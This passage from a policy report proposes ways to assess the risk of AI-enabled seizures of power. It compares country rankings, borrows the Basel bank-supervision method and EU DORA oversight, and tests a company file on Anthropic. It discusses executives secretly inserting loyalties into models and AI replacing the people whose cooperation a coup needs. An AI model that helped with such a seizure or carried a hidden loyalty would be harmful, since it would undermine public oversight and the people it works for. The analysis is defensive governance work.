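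### What the evidence cannot show about AI

None of these studies involved AI or seizures of power. The investors judged one imaginary country and did not have to divide their time or money between countries. The most likely users of an index of AI-enabled power seizure are officials, grant-makers and researchers. Many of them already know where companies build frontier AI, so they might be harder to mislead than a student choosing a college.

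Governments' reactions are a poor guide too. By 2015, more than 50 governments had reform committees that used the World Bank's data. Countries with such committees rose about 1.03 places for each reform, compared with 0.55 elsewhere, which suggests that they chose reforms with the ranking in mind. Doshi and colleagues found no systematic evidence of gaming, but they cite a study in which the formal rules that the index measured had little to do with what companies experienced. A president planning a self-coup might improve the country's score by passing a strict law on military AI and then ignore it.

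There is also little evidence on whether a country ranking would draw attention away from companies. *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) argues that a precise indicator can lead governments with limited resources to neglect related public goods that it does not measure. Funders might likewise neglect unranked companies, but this is only an analogy.

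A more direct test would adapt the investor experiment. Researchers could give three groups of grant-makers the same facts about ten countries and three companies. One group would also see a ranking by likelihood, another would see a ranking by expected harm, and the third would see no ranking. Each person would then divide a fixed budget among the countries and companies. If the groups divided it similarly, the case that rankings misdirect attention would be much weaker.

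### Weighting the scores by reach

The most direct way to correct a country ranking is to multiply each country's likelihood score by the number of people a seizure there would affect. Counting only the country's own population would give India more weight than the United States whatever their roles in AI, so the weight would also need to include the chance that a seizure spreads to other countries.

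This answers the charge in principle, but nobody knows the chance of spread. In the example, raising it from zero to 50 percent makes the leading state's result about twelve times as large, so the final ranking would mostly reflect one guess by its publisher. Publishing a range, and stating the chance of spread at which two countries change places, would be more honest. Permanence would need a range as well.

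Weighting also makes a ranking less useful for pressuring governments. A government can strengthen its courts, but it can do little about its population size and would not want to give up a lead in AI. A leading state might therefore stay near the top of the list even after years of reform. Publishing likelihood and expected harm separately would let governments track their progress while still showing funders how much is at stake.

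Powerful countries may also resist a poor ranking. A 2013 review, under pressure from China, which disliked its place in the World Bank's Doing Business rankings, recommended removing them. The Bank kept them, but a smaller organisation might find it harder to ignore a government it needed for data or money.

### Publishing tiers or profiles

Grouping countries into tiers would avoid suggesting more precision than the data have. Chile rose and fell in the World Bank's Doing Business rankings as its governments changed. The Center for Global Development found that changes in the bank's method caused these swings, while Chile's laws and policies hardly changed. The bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile. A 2026 opinion article on Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* recommended treating France, the United States and Norway as a cluster because their scores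 ranged only from 88.5 to 88.8.

Grouping countries into tiers helps with small differences between them, but it doesn't account for how far the effects of a power seizure would reach. The United States has most of the world's recent AI compute and Norway has very little, yet they would share a tier. Tiers based on likelihood would put a leading AI state with fairly strong institutions among the safest countries.

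The publisher could fix this by putting every leading state in a "study closely" tier, however unlikely a seizure there seemed. The trafficking report gives some reason to expect this to work, since even countries with its best rating were more likely to act than countries it left out. The publisher would have to make clear that the tier reflects the size of the consequences, or readers might think it considered a seizure likely in every leading state.

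A country profile can list separately the factors that a ranking combines into one score. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) profiles 12 countries and blocs across six parts of the AI supply chain, including chips, energy and models. It assesses how much control each has over AI and how well it could keep its AI capabilities going during a disruption. A profile for power seizure could similarly list likelihood, reach and permanence separately. It could also name the company that supplies the government's AI, so that readers could see if, for example, forty countries shared a supplier.

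Profiles best address the concern that a country ranking misdirects attention, but they may also attract the least attention. Luca and Smith found that applicants did not respond to ranks in an alphabetical list, so alphabetical profiles might have little influence on the public. This is a serious drawback for an organisation that wants to raise awareness, but it matters less to a government office or a grant-maker that will read the profiles anyway.

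### Using the index only to direct help

Defenders of a ranking could also limit its purpose to deciding which exposed countries should get help, such as advice on emergency powers, training for judges or reviews of contracts with AI suppliers. Most of the objection would then no longer apply, because nobody would be using the index to compare Zambia with the United States. Likelihood is a reasonable guide among countries where a coup's effects would probably be domestic, although population still matters. A 2 percent risk in a country of 60 million affects ten times as many people in expectation as a 4 percent risk in a country of 3 million.

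It is hard to ensure that a public index is used only for its intended purpose. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, has chosen which countries to fund using indicators from many other organisations, including parts of the Doing Business index. It generally rewarded countries that scored well. An agency that used a power-seizure index the same way would withdraw help from the countries that most needed it.

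The help would also have to reach the right institutions. In a country at risk of a self-coup, money for "AI security" sent through the president's office could pay for the systems the president planned to use in the coup. Courts, legislatures and election commissions would usually be safer recipients, and an index that scored them separately would show donors which were weakest.

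## How an assessment of a few states and companies could be built

Bank supervisors already assess a short list of companies whose failure would harm other countries. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, first named such banks in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that the latest list, from 25 November 2026, has 29 banks, including JPMorgan Chase and five from China. An assessment of power seizure could borrow how supervisors choose these banks and how they divide the work of monitoring them.

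### The Basel method

The method comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. Its *Global systemically important banks* bases a bank's score on how much harm its failure would do to the world economy, not how likely it is to fail. Putting a bank on the list is therefore not an accusation, and supervisors can judge its riskiness separately.

The score combines 13 indicators in five categories. For each indicator, the Committee compares the bank with a large sample of banks:

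indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount / total for the sample).

A bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. The Committee combines the indicators within each category and then averages the categories, so each counts for 20 percent. Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 200 for cross-border activity, 100 for interconnectedness, 400 for substitutability and 100 for complexity. Its overall score is

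(300 + 200 + 100 + 400 + 100) / 5 = 220.

The cut-off is 130, so this bank goes on the list. Listed banks fall into buckets 100 points wide, and those in higher buckets must hold more capital to absorb losses. This bank would be in the lowest bucket, from 130 to 229. The Committee repeats the assessment every year. Supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cut-off, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence.

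Most of the categories have a rough counterpart in AI:

| Category | What the Basel method measures | Possible counterpart for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Compute it owns or rents |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Foreign governments that use its models |
| Interconnectedness | Ties to other financial institutions | Developers and cloud companies that depend on it |
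| Substitutability | Payments, custody of assets, underwriting and trading | How long its main customers would need to replace it |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value or held for trading | None that is close |

Averaging the categories would work badly for AI. A small company with by far the best model might have little compute and few foreign customers, so its average could fall below the cut-off. Listing any company that meets at least one criterion would be safer. The Committee also caps the substitutability score at 500, because banks that dominated payments and custody were scoring higher than it had intended. A cap would make little sense for AI, where a company that nobody can replace is one of the main things to worry about.

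The biggest difference is in the data. The Basel Committee uses figures that banks supply and national authorities validate, and banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 indicators. AI companies have no similar duty to publish how much compute their own staff use or which ministries depend on their models. They may also have less reason to be honest, because an executive who seized power would gain from doing so, while bank executives usually lose when their bank fails.

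### Home and host supervisors

A bank with branches in 30 countries has one home supervisor and many host supervisors. Under the Basel Committee's core principles (2024), the home supervisor oversees the group worldwide and can visit its foreign offices. Each host supervisor oversees the local operations and holds them to the same standards as domestic banks.

The supervisors of each large international bank exchange information through a standing group called a "college". The Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) lets the home supervisor decide membership, and warns that members of a large college may share less with one another. But a host country's supervisor can merit a seat because the bank is important to the country's economy, even if the country accounts for little of the bank's business. This rule would be useful for AI, because a country might provide a tiny share of OpenAI's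 revenue while running its whole tax office on OpenAI's models.

The arrangement relies on the home supervisor being trustworthy. In a self-coup, the officials who ran an American company's college might answer to the president who was seizing power. They could withhold a warning from the hosts or leave a country out. Colleges generally do not make decisions, so the other members could not overrule those officials. Host countries would need some information of their own.

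One Basel rule does guard against favouritism. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the requirements for its own bank than to raise them. Applied to AI, the rule would make it harder for the US government to remove an American company from the list than to add one.

### Rules that already single out companies

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial supervisors oversee technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* announced the first designations on 18 November 2025. The authorities started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* counts 19 designated companies. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of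 critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle among them, and includes systemic relevance, substitutability and concentration among the criteria. Those four are among the largest owners of AI compute.

According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, designated companies can face audits, governance reviews, duties to report incidents and possibly on-site inspections. A company that refuses to provide information can face daily fines. But an inspection outside the EU needs the company's consent, and the local authorities must not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

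DORA's purpose is to keep banks running, so its inspectors have little reason to ask whether a chief executive could give a model a secret loyalty. It also does not yet cover specialist AI developers. Regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 signalled that it could eventually do so, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to AI developers. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of their risk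 assessments for using models internally.

The framework has to explain how the company protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. This comes close to covering secret loyalties, but a change ordered by the chief executive might count as authorised. The law also defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries or financial damage from certain kinds of incident, and a bloodless seizure of power might cause none of these. California receives documents under the law but gains no general right to inspect the company.

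In 2025, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed "entity-based regulation", which would apply to companies based on their own characteristics, such as how much they spend on AI research, rather than the properties of a particular model. They argue that much of the risk arises from what a company does as a whole, including how it uses models it has not released. This approach suits power seizure well, because an executive might try to seize power with a model the company never releases. But it is only a proposal, so it doesn't give anyone a right to information from companies.

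### Three linked parts

None of these rules connects a company to the state that someone might seize. An assessment could do so with three sets of records:

| Part | What goes in | Who could compile it | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| State files | States where a seizure would bring control of a near-frontier company and enough compute to keep it there | Independent country experts, with help from legislative auditors | Emergency powers, a new command for autonomous forces, centralised AI development |
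| Company files | Companies within a year of the best model, or that an army or ministry could not replace within a month | Inspectors whom the company cannot dismiss | A change of control, a powerful model kept for a few users, a dispute with the government |
| Connections record | Foreign AI used by armies, police, election bodies and central ministries, and large foreign-run data centres | Purchasing offices and companies, each reporting separately | A new supplier, a cut-off, an emergency in the customer's country |

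The state files would cover the United States and China for now. Each would record whose cooperation a group would need to seize power and which of those people AI could replace. It would also list the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend, such as technical experts who work for the legislature and a ban on government AI serving partisan interests. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to a coup, though removing some would require more than one person's agreement, so each file should record who could remove each safeguard and how quickly.

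A company's file would record whether the developer's rules forbid its models from helping with a coup and whether several independent groups have tested this. Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems that do research to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties, and they want security that works against senior executives. An inspector could test both by having someone with a chief executive's access try to alter a model secretly.

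The one-month limit for replacing a supplier is a compromise. A coup can be over within a week, but few governments could change a major supplier that fast. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. With this limit, the assessment would include some cloud companies that build no frontier models.

DORA's registers are a good model for the connections record because the customers fill them in. But a government planning a self-coup might leave out its most important contract, so companies should report their government customers too. Any contract that appears on only one list would deserve a closer look. A data centre could qualify if it has the equivalent of 8,000 H100 chips, which could run about 100,000 AI officials by the earlier rough calculation.

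For example, suppose the defence minister of country A used a model built in B and hosted in C. If A declared an emergency, the connections record would show who supplied the ministry and where the model ran. The company's file would show who could close the account and whether staff could see how the minister was using the model. If B were a leading state, its file would show whether its government was likely to help the minister or stop him. The assessors could then describe the minister's most plausible route to power and identify who could still block it.

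### A trial run on Anthropic

Anthropic is a good company to try this on, because its plan to sell shares to the public forced it to disclose a lot. Filling in its file from public facts gives the following:

| Question | What is public | What is still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Does it qualify? | Yes. The Future of Life Institute considered its Mythos model the strongest in July 2026 | How far its unreleased models are ahead of rivals' |
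| Who controls it? | A trust elects most of the board; the co-founders have 50.1 percent of most other votes | How the founders would vote in a conflict |
| Who gets restricted models? | Selected organisations received Mythos through Project Glasswing | Which staff and officials have access, and how much compute they can use |
| Who can change a model? | In 2025, Anthropic announced two-person approval for access to model weights | Whether changes to training need it too, and whether an AI system can be one of the approvers |
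| How does it get on with its own government? | The Pentagon excluded it, it sued, and it limited access to Mythos at the White House's request | What officials ask for in private |
| Who could cut it off? | It rents most of its compute from cloud companies | When those companies could suspend it |
| Which foreign governments depend on it? | No complete list | Most of the answer |

These facts show how votes are divided, but not whether a senior executive could secretly make a model loyal to himself, which matters more. California's law would add little information about this. A Chinese developer's file would probably be missing even more information.

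The trial also shows that the file would need updating more than once a year. Four events between March and October 2026 would each have prompted a review: the Pentagon's exclusion order, the limited release of Mythos, the appeals court's ruling and the share filing. With annual updates like those for banks, the file would have been out of date for most of the year.

### Secrecy and newcomers

A good rule would be to count an unanswered question as a bad answer unless an independent inspector had seen the evidence in confidence. Without this rule, assessors would be tempted to guess or to leave the question out. A company with a good reason for secrecy could avoid the penalty by showing the inspector its evidence. The assessment should also give the source of every answer, since an inspector's finding is stronger evidence than a company's own statement.

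Publishing the individual answers would make the files useful to others. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, they were able to use a health security index well because it published its underlying indicators. They found no cybersecurity index that published its indicators in a useful way, and they often struggled to get recent information.

But some answers should stay secret. A complete file would list the people whose cooperation a coup needs, which of them AI could replace and which safeguards are easiest to remove, and this information would also be useful to someone planning a coup. The public version could describe a weakness in general terms, while the details went to several bodies that do not answer to the same person, such as a legislative committee and a court. Sharing the details more widely raises the risk of a leak, but giving them only to the executive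 branch could put them in the hands of the person the assessment was meant to guard against.

A short list might also miss a new company. The Basel Committee reduces this risk by collecting data on many more banks than it lists. Its sample includes the 75 largest banks, those on the previous year's list and any that national supervisors add. AI assessors could similarly screen every company that buys a large number of chips or spends heavily on research. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell would fall outside the "large" category of California's law, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. A company that reached the frontier without spending much could fall outside both, so the company files need a criterion based on the model itself.

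Keeping the assessment current is a harder problem. The bank list published in November 2025 used data from the end of 2024. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, as in Cotra's example, a delay that long would equal about nine years of progress at today's pace. Assessors would then need continuous reports on compute and internal testing, and even these might come too late if a company hid its best model.

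### Countries left off the list

The connections record covers importing countries only if they use foreign suppliers. It would miss a president who ran a downloaded model on a few hundred chips, whereas a country index would at least include the president's country.

Banking regulation partly addresses this too, because national regulators keep their own lists of banks that matter at home, even if their failure would hardly affect other countries. Countries that import AI could likewise list the systems their police and ministries could not do without, including downloaded ones. This would work best where the legislature or an independent auditor drew up the list. In the countries most at risk, the president might control both, and outsiders would then have to rely on journalists, opposition politicians and former officials.

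### No authority over both Washington and Beijing

Nobody could order the United States and China to disclose their records. The Basel Committee has no such power over banks either. It makes recommendations, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and national authorities make the final decisions, and each country puts the rules into its own law. American and Chinese banks have still appeared together for years on the FSB's list of global systemically important banks.

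That precedent is encouraging for the company files. Both governments might accept a list based on how much depends on a company, particularly if the list didn't claim to know what the company's leaders intend. They would be less willing to share the data behind it, because the abilities of an unreleased model may be a military secret, which the size of a bank's payments business rarely is. Governments had also seen in the 2008 financial crisis how a failing bank could harm other countries, and no AI-enabled coup has yet given them a similar reason to cooperate.

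The state files are much less likely to succeed as an official project. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to invite foreigners to study how its leader could escape the remaining checks on his power. Universities and nonprofits could compile these files without permission, as V-Dem does for democracy, but they would see only what was public or what insiders told them. American and Chinese teams could answer the same questions about both countries and publish their answers side by side. But Chinese researchers might not be free to write honestly about their leaders, so the file on China might have to rely more on people outside the country.

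Other governments do not have to wait for the two to agree. The EU designated American cloud companies because European banks depended on them, and it could demand similar information from AI developers that sell to member states' ministries. A group of smaller importing countries could put the same conditions in their contracts, including a requirement that the supplier tell the legislature if it suspends service or changes the model. These governments would have leverage only while the companies wanted their business. They would have none over a company that sold nothing abroad or a leader who no longer listened to foreign customers.
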